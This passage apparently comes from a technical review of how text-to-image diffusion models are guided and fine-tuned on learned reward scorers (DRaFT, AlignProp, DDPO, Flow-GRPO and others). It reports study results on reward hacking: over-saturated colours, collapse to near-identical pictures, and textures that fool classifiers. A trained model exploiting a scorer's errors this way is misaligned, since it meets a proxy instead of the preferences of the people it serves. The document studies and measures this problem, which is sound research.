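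People also disagreed with the aesthetic score. DNO's pictures scored higher, but 100 participants preferred MIRA's in 80.3% of comparisons. On the newer SDXL, with HPSv2 as the reward, people preferred MIRA to DNO in only 55.8% of comparisons. On SDXL-Turbo, they preferred MIRA to ReNO in 63.4%. These studies compare methods with each other, so they don't show whether DNO's pictures were also worse than the ones it started from.

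For some rewards, simple selection is enough. Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA the same running time as best-of-50 and had GPT-4o choose between the results for 45 animal prompts. When the reward was the aesthetic score, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's picture for only 24 of 45 prompts, close to an even split. When the reward was darkness or brightness, it preferred MIRA's picture for 80% and 82% of prompts, respectively. The base model rarely makes an unusually dark or bright picture of an animal, so best-of-50 had few such pictures to choose from.

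### Steering with a classifier

The methods so far adjust the noise and then run the generator as usual, but classifier guidance changes the denoising steps. Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol introduced it in 2021 for generators that produce images of a requested ImageNet category.

At each step, the generator looks at an unfinished picture z and estimates the noise in it, ε(z, c), given the category c. A separate classifier, which has learned from noisy pictures, estimates the probability p(c | z) that the picture belongs to the category. As Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, write it, guidance replaces the noise estimate with

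ε̃(z, c) = ε(z, c) − w·σ·∇_z log p(c | z)

where σ is the noise level and w the guidance strength. The generator removes the estimated noise, so subtracting the gradient pushes the picture towards a higher probability for the category. In theory, the probability of each picture is multiplied by about p(c | z)^w. If the classifier gives one picture a probability of 0.9 and another 0.3, then w = 1 makes the first three times as likely relative to the second as before, and w = 2 makes it nine times as likely.

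Classifier guidance greatly improved the Inception Score and FID, but Ho and Salimans asked whether those gains were real or came from fooling Inception, the classifier both metrics depend on. Attackers also make adversarial examples by repeatedly following a classifier's gradient. Guidance follows the gradient of a different classifier, so its images would fool Inception only if the errors transferred from one network to the other, as they sometimes do.

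To find out, they built a form of guidance without a classifier. During training, they randomly withheld the category so that one network learned to estimate the noise both with and without it. They then exaggerated the difference between the two estimates:

ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w)·ε(z, c) − w·ε(z)

The table shows the results for 128 × 128 pictures with 256 denoising steps.

| Guidance strength w | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
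|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little classifier-free guidance improved both FID and Inception Score. Stronger guidance kept raising the Inception Score but worsened FID because the images became less varied. Classifier guidance shows the same pattern, and its best published FID at this image size was 2.97, slightly worse than that of classifier-free guidance.

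The experiment shows that guidance can improve these metrics without attacking a classifier, though it doesn't rule out that classifier guidance gets some of its gains from such attacks. Ho and Salimans also noticed saturated colours in strongly guided pictures, even though no scorer was involved, so saturation alone doesn't show that a generator has exploited a scorer.

### Steering with a robust classifier

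Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, tested classifier guidance more directly by replacing the classifier with an adversarially trained one. They had theoretical reason to distrust an ordinary classifier's gradients, because the training loss depends only on the classifier's outputs, and earlier work had proved that the gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting that loss or the accuracy.

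The classifier had the same design as Dhariwal and Nichol's and was trained with Madry's method, adapted to noisy pictures. Before attacking each training picture, the program added random noise to match a denoising step. It stopped the attack as soon as the classifier got the picture wrong, or after seven gradient steps at most. Stopping early mattered because very noisy pictures are hard to classify even without an attack.

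The researchers guided the same generator with each classifier and made 50,000 pictures. Precision estimates how many generated pictures look like real ones, and recall measures their variety.

| | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Most of the FID improvement from ordinary guidance was probably real. Switching to the robust classifier, whose gradients contain much less adversarial noise, made FID slightly better. If ordinary guidance had improved FID mainly by fooling Inception, the switch should have removed most of the improvement.

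The robust classifier's advantage was modest. Kawar and colleagues showed people 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same category and starting noise, and asked which picture was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest saw no difference. The team ran each classifier at its best-performing guidance strength, which was twice as high for the robust one. Stronger guidance tends to raise precision and lower recall, so the difference in strength may explain part of the difference in those two measures.

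Ordinary guidance may work as well as it does because its classifier is trained on noisy images. Kawar and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on random noise makes gradients somewhat easier for people to interpret, though less so than adversarial training. The generator probably helps too, since each denoising step moves the picture back towards a plausible image.

A typical preference model has neither kind of training. It learns from finished, clean pictures, and the Bradley-Terry penalty doesn't directly require its gradient to point towards pictures that people prefer. Kawar and colleagues illustrated the possible effect by changing the pixels of clean photographs to raise a classifier's probability for another category. The ordinary classifier's changes contained more adversarial noise, while the robust classifier's looked more like the new category. It is therefore safer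 to pass an ordinary scorer's gradient through a generator, as ReNO does, than to apply it directly to the pixels, although DNO also does this and still lost the fly.

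## Training a generator on a score

Selection and noise search need extra computing power for every picture. Training uses it once, to change the generator's weights so that an ordinary draw of noise tends to give a higher-scoring picture. Best-of-n selection can make any picture at most n times as likely as before, but training removes that safeguard because thousands of weight updates have no such limit.

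If the scorer is differentiable, a program can update the generator's weights by sending the scorer's gradient back through the denoising steps. Otherwise, it can use only the score, and make the steps that led to high scores more likely.

### Sending the gradient into the weights

Let θ be the generator's weights, c the prompt, x_T the starting noise and r the scorer. Gradient training solves this problem:

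maximise over θ: E[ r( sample(θ, c, x_T), c ) ]

ReNO maximises a similar quantity by changing the noise for a single picture. Training a generator instead draws the noise and prompts at random and changes θ, which affects every picture the generator will make.

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduce their version, DRaFT, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. Their generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, runs its network 50 times per picture, so a full gradient has to pass back through all 50 runs. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) introduce a similar method, AlignProp, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*. They estimate that passing the gradient back through every run would normally take about a terabyte of graphics memory, and they cut that to 15 gigabytes with two standard techniques. LoRA freezes the original weights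 and trains only small added matrices, and gradient checkpointing stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed.

An earlier method, ReFL, avoids most of the memory cost. Xu and colleagues developed it alongside ImageReward, and each round works as follows:

1. The program updates the generator once on ordinary captioned images, which slows overfitting to the scorer.
2. It starts a new picture and stops at a random point in the last 10 of 40 denoising steps.
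3. It predicts the finished picture from there in a single jump, and ImageReward scores the prediction.
4. It updates the weights with the gradient from that jump alone.

### How far back the gradient should go

Clark and colleagues also tried passing the gradient back through only the last K steps. The table shows the average HPSv2 score after training on HPSv2 with different values of K.

| Steps the gradient passes through | HPSv2 score |
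|---|---|
| No training | 0.270 |
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 50 (all) | 0.303 |

Passing the gradient back through fewer steps saves computing power, and it also gave higher scores. Clark and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to exploding gradients. Each extra step multiplies the gradient by another set of derivatives, so the gradient can become very large. Limiting its length reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

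A gradient from the last step alone can still change the whole process, because every step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues switched on the trained LoRA matrices for only the last few steps, the pictures changed little. The matrices had to be on for at least 10 to 20 steps to change the pictures substantially.

Other teams got different results. Xu and colleagues found that using only the last step made training unstable, which is why ReFL picks a step at random. Prabhudesai and colleagues did best with a random K between 0 and 50 for each update, which gave an average HPSv2 score of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for K = 10 and 2.91 for K = 1 (they appear to multiply the scores by ten). The teams used different training settings, which may explain the disagreement. These comparisons mostly show which K raises the reward fastest, and that K isn't necessarily the one that makes the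 best pictures.

### Collapse

Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion to score highly on the aesthetic predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the generator produced high-scoring images that were very similar to one another.

If one picture gets the highest possible aesthetic score, a generator trained to maximise its average score can do so by drawing that picture every time, whether the prompt is "cat" or "horse". Clark and colleagues tried to prevent this collapse by randomly disabling parts of the scoring model during training, but it still happened when they disabled 95% of them.

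When Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the gradient through all the steps, the generator collapsed within two passes over the training prompts and then drew the same image for any prompt. They introduced the random K to counter this, but still list over-optimisation as an unsolved problem.

Training on a preference model should make a total collapse less likely, because the model receives the prompt. In a longer run, Clark and colleagues trained on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor. The tuned generator almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, which the base model did less than half the time. But the tuned generator sometimes added elaborate detail when the prompt called for a simple drawing.

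Training a generator on one preference model also raises its score on another, but by less. Training on PickScore raised the HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.288, just under a quarter of the rise from training on HPSv2 itself. Both scorers start from the same CLIP network, so part of this rise may come from biases they share.

Clark and colleagues also deliberately trained a generator to fool a classifier. They used prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded pictures that an ImageNet classifier labelled "cat". The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. This is a small example, but it fits the earlier argument that images a generator makes to fool a model will still look like pictures.

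### Training compared with best-of-64

Xu and colleagues compared ReFL with generating 64 pictures and keeping the one ImageReward scored highest (best-of-64). On prompts from real users, people preferred the ReFL generator's pictures to those of untuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 in 58.4% of comparisons, and preferred the best-of-64 pictures to the untuned generator's in 73.3%. The average ImageReward score was 0.11 for the untuned generator, 0.61 for ReFL and 1.34 for best-of-64.

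Both win rates are against the untuned generator, so they don't show how often people would choose a best-of-64 picture over a ReFL picture. The annotators ranked the outputs of all the methods together, and best-of-64 won 676 comparisons to ReFL's 512, but those totals include wins over other methods. Selection probably gave better pictures in this test, but generating them took 64 times as much computation. ReFL wasn't an unusually weak training method. When Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2, ReFL scored 0.343 and the best version of DRaFT scored 0.354.

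### Learning from the score alone

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they lead to a high reward. This requires the probability of each action, but for a diffusion model the probability of a whole picture is too hard to compute. Black and colleagues solved this with DDPO, a method that treats denoising as a sequence of decisions.

At each step, the network receives an unfinished picture x_t and predicts an average μ for the next, slightly cleaner one. The sampler then adds random noise of a known size σ_t. The probability of each step is therefore easy to calculate, and the reward arrives only after the last one. DDPO estimates the gradient as

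E[ r(x₀, c) · Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

Here log p equals −‖x_{t−1} − μ‖² / (2σ_t²) plus a constant, so making a step more likely means moving μ towards the picture that the step produced. Suppose random noise pushes one picture towards a brighter sky, and that picture gets a high score. The update then makes the network predict slightly brighter skies from similar unfinished pictures. In practice the program first subtracts an average from the rewards, so that the update moves μ away from the steps that led to low-scoring pictures.

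The scorer doesn't have to be differentiable, so the score can come from an object detector, a written answer from LLaVA (as in the turtle example) or the size of a file. But each picture takes dozens of random steps to generate and gets only one score, which doesn't show which steps helped. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. They used corrected results for DDPO because a bug had affected the aesthetic results in the original DDPO paper. The corrected version reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored pictures.

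Black and colleagues also rewarded the generator for incompressibility, that is, for making pictures with the largest possible JPEG files. JPEG uses few bytes for smooth areas and many for random fine detail. The generator eventually produced noise with no recognisable content. Clark and colleagues pursued a similar goal using gradients, and their pictures also developed harsh texture and lost content. One result was an octopus with more than eight arms.

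Neither generator exploited an error in its reward, because noise is hard to compress. But the DDPO run shows that training on the score alone can turn a generator of plausible pictures into a generator of static. Best-of-64 sampling could never change the output that much. Training on a learned scorer allows the generator to change just as much, and the scorer adds errors of its own.

### Flow-GRPO

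Newer generators are often flow models, which normally make no random choices after the starting noise. Reinforcement learning needs such choices because it works by making some more likely and others less likely. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds noise at each step and adjusts the direction of the step to compensate, so that in theory the pictures at every noise level follow the same distribution as before. It also trains on pictures made in 10 steps instead of 40, which made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward.

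The rest of the method comes from GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm developed for language models. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures, and the program converts each reward R into an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Pictures with positive advantages become more likely, and pictures with negative ones less likely.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three kinds of reward. For GenEval prompts, an object detector checks the picture, and the reward for counting is

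1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested

A picture with three cups instead of four gets a reward of 0.75. The reward for text falls with the number of characters that would have to change, so a sign meant to read "fuel low" gets 0.875 if one of its eight characters is wrong. The third reward was PickScore.

GenEval accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, and text accuracy from 59% to 92%. The team tested on new prompts but used the same automatic checks as in training, so the generator could have just learned to satisfy those checks. Other results suggest that it did learn to count and arrange objects. The GenEval score rose from 64% to 90% on types of object left out of training. After training on groups of two to four objects, the generator drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13% before training. On T2I-CompBench++, a different benchmark, the score for left-right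 and up-down relationships nearly doubled, while the texture score fell slightly.

Liu and colleagues claim that "very little reward hacking occurred". They checked this by generating images from the varied DrawBench prompts and rating them with scorers they hadn't used in training. After GenEval training, the aesthetic score fell from 5.39 to 5.25 and the quality metric DeQA fell from 4.07 to 4.01, while ImageReward, PickScore and UnifiedReward rose.

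That result depends on a KL penalty, discussed in a later section, which keeps the generator close to the base model. Without the penalty, the generator still reached 95% on GenEval, but DeQA fell to 2.77. The five checks are also all learned scorers, and Hong and colleagues found that several scorers, including the aesthetic predictor, often miss distorted objects. An average over single pictures can't detect a loss of variety either. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, the quality scores held up, but different draws of noise gave nearly identical pictures. They acknowledge that some prompts still produce reward hacking with the penalty.

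*DiffusionNFT* (2025) trains on scores without calculating the probability of each denoising step. The program scores the generator's finished pictures, then adds noise to them as in ordinary training. It trains the network to move its predictions towards the high-scoring pictures and away from the low-scoring ones. The generator can therefore use any sampling method, including one with no random steps. But the update still follows the score, so the method doesn't by itself protect against a scorer's errors.

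### Magnifying tiny differences

GRPO's advantage formula discards the size of the score differences within a group. Suppose three pictures score 0.280, 0.281 and 0.282. Their average is 0.281 and their standard deviation is about 0.0008, so their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Three pictures that score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 get the same advantages. The generator therefore learns as much from a difference of 0.002, which may be just scorer error, as from a difference of 0.4.

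This matters more as training goes on. Once most of the pictures for a prompt are good, the real differences between them shrink, and a slight bias towards strong colour can decide the ranking. The developer could leave out the division, but then the few prompts with large score differences would dominate the training.

*Pref-GRPO*, which reported the over-saturated FLUX.1-dev pictures, attributes reward hacking to this magnification and replaces the scores with comparisons. A vision-language judge compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. The program then normalises these win rates as before.

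Win rates don't make the updates smaller. If the judge ranks three nearly identical pictures consistently, their win rates are 0, 0.5 and 1, which again give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The method helps if the judge is better than the original scorer at ordering similar pictures. It can also help when the judge has no real basis for choosing. If picture A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three have the same win rate and the group has no effect on the training. But a judge that consistently prefers glossier pictures would reward gloss in every group, however slight the difference.

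### A limit that often fails to apply

GRPO can reuse a batch of pictures for several updates, so it needs a way to stop the generator from moving too far on old data. It compares the probability of each step under the current weights with its probability under the weights that made the picture:

ρ = p_new(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)

For a picture with a positive advantage, the reward for making a step more likely is clipped, meaning it stops growing once ρ passes an upper limit slightly above 1.

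*GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports that clipping often fails in flow models because the ratios tend to fall below 1. The formula for a single step shows how this can happen. If an update moves the predicted average by a distance d, and the noise at that step has size s, then the logarithm of ρ averages

−d² / (2s²)

over the steps that the old weights would produce. More than half of the ratios are therefore below 1, and many steps with positive advantages never reach the upper limit. The value of s also changes during denoising, so the same limit is tight at some steps and loose at others. *GRPO-Guard* rescales the ratios at each step so that the limit applies more evenly, and also balances how much each step contributes to the update.

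Better clipping should slow over-optimisation, but it can't prevent it, because clipping limits how far the generator moves from the weights that made the latest batch, and those weights move away from the base model with every round.

### Does access to the gradient make hacking worse?

Gradient training has a reputation for being easier to hack. Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that their method, AlignProp, may over-optimise an imperfect reward because it relies on the reward's gradient. A possible reason is that reward hacking is, in Kim and Sim's view, a form of adversarial attack, and the strongest attacks on classifiers and quality metrics follow the gradient.

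Gradient training is faster than score-only training, so it can reach damaging scores sooner. On the same four graphics cards, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. A survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), also reports that gradient methods are faster and often reach a higher final reward. A developer can deal with the speed by stopping earlier. It would be more serious if gradient training did more damage than score-only training at the same reward.

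In Prabhudesai and colleagues' human ratings, people preferred AlignProp's pictures to DDPO's for quality in 82.4% of comparisons, and for matching the prompt in 63.6%. After 100 rounds of training on HPSv2, AlignProp had raised the score on the training prompts from 2.74 to 3.30, and DDPO only to 2.87. The ratings show that gradient training can raise a preference score a long way and still please people, but they don't compare the two methods at equal reward, because DDPO had barely changed the generator by then.

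Xu and colleagues' results allow a comparison at nearly equal scores, though with selection instead of reinforcement learning. Pictures from the generator trained on ImageReward with ReFL averaged 0.61 on that scorer. When the team instead used HPS, the predecessor of HPSv2, to select the best of 64 pictures, the selected pictures averaged 0.63 on ImageReward. In comparisons with the untuned generator's pictures, people preferred the ReFL pictures 58.4% of the time and the selected pictures 67.2% of the time. Some of ReFL's score may therefore reflect quirks of ImageReward. But the selected pictures may also have been better in ways that HPS measures and ImageReward does not.

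Training only on a score also goes wrong when the scorer's gradients aren't used. It produced the over-saturated FLUX.1-dev pictures, the turtles with a written number and the near-identical pictures from training on PickScore. Xu and colleagues also tested RAFT, which repeatedly generates pictures, keeps those with the highest scores and trains the generator on them. The tuned generator's win rate against the untuned one was 49.9% after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. Repeated training on a generator's own output can also cause damage, so the scorer may not be the only cause of the decline.

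For the same random sampling process, DDPO's basic update and a full gradient point in the same direction on average, because both increase the same average reward. In theory, the two approaches should therefore have similar long-run effects. DDPO's estimate is much noisier, which slows training but doesn't steer it away from the scorer's weak points. Cutting the gradient short could make a difference, however, because Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the early denoising steps mainly determine a picture's content and the late ones its fine detail. A gradient from only the last step might therefore favour changes in texture, where many scorers are easiest to fool.

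Researchers could compare the two methods directly by using each to train copies of one generator on the same scorer, then saving versions with matching scores. People would rate the pictures, and the researchers would measure how much variety remained. They could also resize the pictures slightly and score them again. If the generator had learned to add invisible patterns during gradient training, its scores should fall further than they would after score-only training, much as resizing removed most of the gain from the IOI attack.

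## What happens to images as the score keeps rising

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation by using a large scorer instead of repeated human ratings. They studied language models, but researchers who work on image generators often cite their results.

The team treated the output of a "gold" scorer with 6 billion parameters as the true preference. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of written answers, then trained smaller scorers on 90,000 of these comparisons. When they optimised a language model against one of the smaller scorers, that scorer's output kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

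### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and let R be the gain in the gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted one formula for each way of optimising:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

Here α sets how much the gold score rises per unit of distance before any losses, and β sets how quickly that rate falls as the distance grows. Both depend on the scorer and the method.

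The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and return to its starting value when d is 5. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly, returning to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small values of d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

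The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the gold score for values up to 60,000.

Scorers with more parameters had a smaller β, so the gold score reached a higher peak. More training comparisons generally helped too, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

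Random error in the scorer can't easily explain why the gold score falls. Suppose a scorer's output is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Choosing an answer that scores 2 points above average then raises the true score by 1 point on average. The scorer overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the scorer learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but a language model can keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops helping.

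KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-n did for the same gain. Plotting the gold score against the smaller scorer's output made the two methods look more alike, though reinforcement learning started behind and reached a higher peak.

The gold scorer was itself a learned model with the same basic design as the scorers it trained. The experiment therefore can't detect where the gold scorer misjudges people's preferences, so real over-optimisation could begin earlier than it does in these curves.

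### Evidence from image generators

Shekhar and Zhang (2025), in *ROCM*, report a similar rise and fall for images. They used the scorer's gradient to update the weights of a consistency model, a type of generator that needs only a few steps (eight here). They repeated the training with penalties of different strengths for moving away from the base model.

With a strong penalty, human preference nearly matched the scorer's prediction. As the penalty weakened, the prediction rose faster than the preference. Preference peaked at a penalty strength of 0.0001 and declined as the penalty weakened further, while the prediction kept rising.

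The paper doesn't explain how it measured human preference for this curve. In the only human study it describes, 10 people compared 300 pairs of pictures from ROCM and a rival method. The curve also uses penalty strength rather than KL divergence, so we can't use it to calculate α and β for images.

Earlier work relied on other scorers instead of people. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 on one scorer and plotted its scores against those of another. They treated a falling or slowly rising curve as a sign of over-optimisation. A fall is better evidence than a slow rise, since scores that measure different qualities needn't rise at the same rate.

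They also compared pictures from AlignProp, which uses the scorer's gradient, and DDPO, which uses only the score, after both had reached an aesthetic score of about 7. In both sets, the pictures had much the same style, background and sunlight. This suggests that the two kinds of training can cause similar visible damage at the same score, though it is a judgement from a few examples.

### One generator trained on four rewards

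Hong and colleagues give the fullest description of how pictures change during training. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an open DeepSeek model that can both read and generate images. They trained separate copies to raise their scores from HPS, from the object detector Grounding DINO, from ORM (a vision-language judge fine-tuned to check whether a picture matches its prompt), and from HPS and Grounding DINO together.

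Each run lasted about 3,000 steps. For HPS, the team plotted only the first 1,200 because the measurements began to collapse soon afterwards.

| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic predictor | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colours, misplaced or poorly formed objects |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety |
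| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic predictor, DeQA | Much the same as for Grounding DINO |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, more moderately | No clear pattern reported | Still saturated and unrealistic |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise steadily under any of the four rewards.

Hong and colleagues regard these mismatches as a direct sign of reward hacking, but a lower score from one model doesn't prove that people would like the pictures less. Training the smaller generator on Grounding DINO lowered its score from the aesthetic predictor. On a separate set of prompts, though, GPT-4o rated the trained generator's pictures more attractive than the original's (0.44 versus 0.38). A simpler scene may also score lower on HPS and still be what the user wanted.

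The team also found structural faults under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

It is less clear that the training caused these faults. In their supplement, Hong and colleagues report scores on EvalAlign, a benchmark that uses a vision-language model to judge how faithful pictures are to reality. After training on HPS, the smaller generator's score fell from 0.764 to 0.757, and the larger one's fell from 0.869 to 0.854. These changes are so small that many of the faults were probably there from the start and training with these rewards didn't remove them.

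### A reward for sound structure

The test with 202 pairs of sound and faulty pictures, described earlier, helps explain this failure. Existing scorers were 39% to 68% accurate, but Hong and colleagues counted each tie as half a correct answer. UnifiedReward's 65% combines 86 correct choices, 24 wrong ones and 92 ties. When it gave the two pictures different scores, it was right 78% of the time. The same is true of Grounding DINO, which tied far more often.

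A group of pictures with tied scores has no effect on training, but scoring a worse picture higher can do harm. The aesthetic predictor never gave a tie and scored the faulty picture higher in 118 of the 202 pairs, so training on its scores could encourage faults.

Hong and colleagues built a new scorer, ArtifactReward, from the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They didn't retrain the model but searched for a better question to ask it, starting with a simple one about whether the picture contained unrealistic artefacts. In each round, a program:

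1. asks the current questions about labelled pictures and collects the mistakes;
2. uses a language model to criticise each question in light of its mistakes and rewrite it;
3. keeps the questions that give the correct answers the highest probability.

One resulting question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no", normalised against "yes" as described earlier.

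ArtifactReward was right on 161 of the 202 pairs (80%), wrong on 39 and tied on 2. The team tuned the question on about 200 pictures, but the paper doesn't specify whether the test pairs exclude them, and it describes no separate test set. If they overlap, 80% is probably too high. The risk is smaller than for a newly trained network, because the tuning changed only the question's wording.

Training results are better evidence that ArtifactReward is useful. The team added it to each reward and had GPT-4o grade pictures generated from the prompts in WISE, a benchmark that requires some general knowledge. One prompt is "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival".

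| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
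| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.596 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

The larger generator trained on HPS alone shows the clearest damage. Its aesthetics grade rose from 0.553 to 0.653, but its realism grade fell from 0.547 to 0.475. The smaller generator started out so poor that every reward improved both grades.

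Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case but lowered the aesthetics grade whenever HPS was part of the reward, probably because the pictures became less colourful, as Hong and colleagues suggest. People might consider the duller pictures an improvement, but the study didn't test this. GPT-4o and ArtifactReward's Qwen model are both vision-language models, so they could share some errors about what looks realistic.

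### Loss of variety

As the runs on the aesthetic predictor showed, a generator that maximises its average score can end up drawing the same picture every time. This can happen even if its scorer makes no mistakes.

A penalty on the KL divergence from the base model weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. In theory, the best generator under a penalty of strength λ multiplies the base model's probability of each picture by a factor proportional to e^(score/λ). Suppose two pictures are equally likely under the base model, but one scores 0.01 higher. With λ = 0.01, the higher-scoring picture becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with λ = 0.001, about 22,000 times as likely.

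In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with GRPO. They also tested their own method, DRIFT, which adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, leaves out the pictures that differ most from the rest of a batch, and gives a bonus for variety.

| Measure | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | DRIFT |
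|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim diversity | 0.647 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.469 |
| Vendi Score | 72.7 | 36.2 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| Recall | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.172 |
| PickScore, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.173 | 0.735 | 0.741 | 0.913 |

DreamSim is a learned measure of how different two pictures look. Recall, the measure of coverage described earlier, is apparently calculated here relative to the base model's own pictures. The Vendi Score estimates how many distinct pictures a set effectively contains, and GRPO cut it in half. Stable Diffusion v1.5 lost a similar amount of variety, with its Vendi Score falling from 79.0 to 36.9.

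Some of this loss of variety may be harmless, because a base model that often ignores the prompt will produce varied pictures partly by making different mistakes. None of the measures separates that variety from the kind users want, such as different breeds of dog in different places.

DRIFT preserved more variety than GRPO and reached a higher PickScore, but its Vendi Score was still 39% below the base model's. Its DreamSim result is weaker evidence than the others because the variety bonus uses DreamSim. A generator can also exploit such a bonus by producing noisy, low-quality pictures, which differ greatly from each other, so Liu and colleagues capped the bonus.

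### The "AI look"

Many people can recognise a generated picture by its gloss, strong colour and soft textures. In July 2025, Black Forest Labs and Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, released a generator meant to avoid this style. The announcement, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, says the model overcomes the "oversaturated 'AI look'". The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* (2025) says its pictures have fewer of the exaggerated textures typical of AI.

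In a passage quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), Krea partly blames the scorers, saying that LAION's aesthetic predictor is strongly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds and "overly soft textures". Developers use this predictor to choose training pictures, so its biases can shape a generator before anyone uses a score as a reward.

LAION used an aesthetic scoring model to select about 600 million pictures from its collection of five billion, and developers trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on that selection. LAION chose a cut-off score of 5 after samples suggested that pictures above that score looked good.

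Krea's other explanation is that developers average incompatible tastes. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of reading notes on Krea's post, says that mixed preferences produce bland compromises with simple symmetric compositions and softened textures. Whether averaging has this effect depends on how people's ratings fall as a picture gets further from their ideal. Suppose half the raters want very bright pictures and half want very dark ones. If everyone tolerates a medium picture fairly well, it can have the highest average rating even though it is nobody's favourite. If people strongly dislike anything far from their ideal but barely distinguish between degrees of "far", the medium picture gets a lower average rating than either extreme.

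According to the same notes, Krea responded by choosing a definite artistic direction and training on fewer than a million hand-picked pictures. Krea was promoting a product with a distinctive style, so its account needs independent support. Its approach also replaces one group's taste with another's.

Independent research supports part of Krea's claim about the aesthetic predictor. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) found that the predictor favours pictures whose captions mention women and tends to filter out those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people. The captions don't show what the predictor responds to in the pictures. It might, for example, favour the glamorous style of many photographs of women. That would fit the celebrity-face experiment, in which most of the preference models favoured attractive faces.

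Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues point out in *Bias at the End of the Score* that developers may use the same kinds of scorer to filter training data, train a generator, evaluate it and filter its final output. A bias toward soft textures can therefore influence the images at one stage and then raise their scores at the next.

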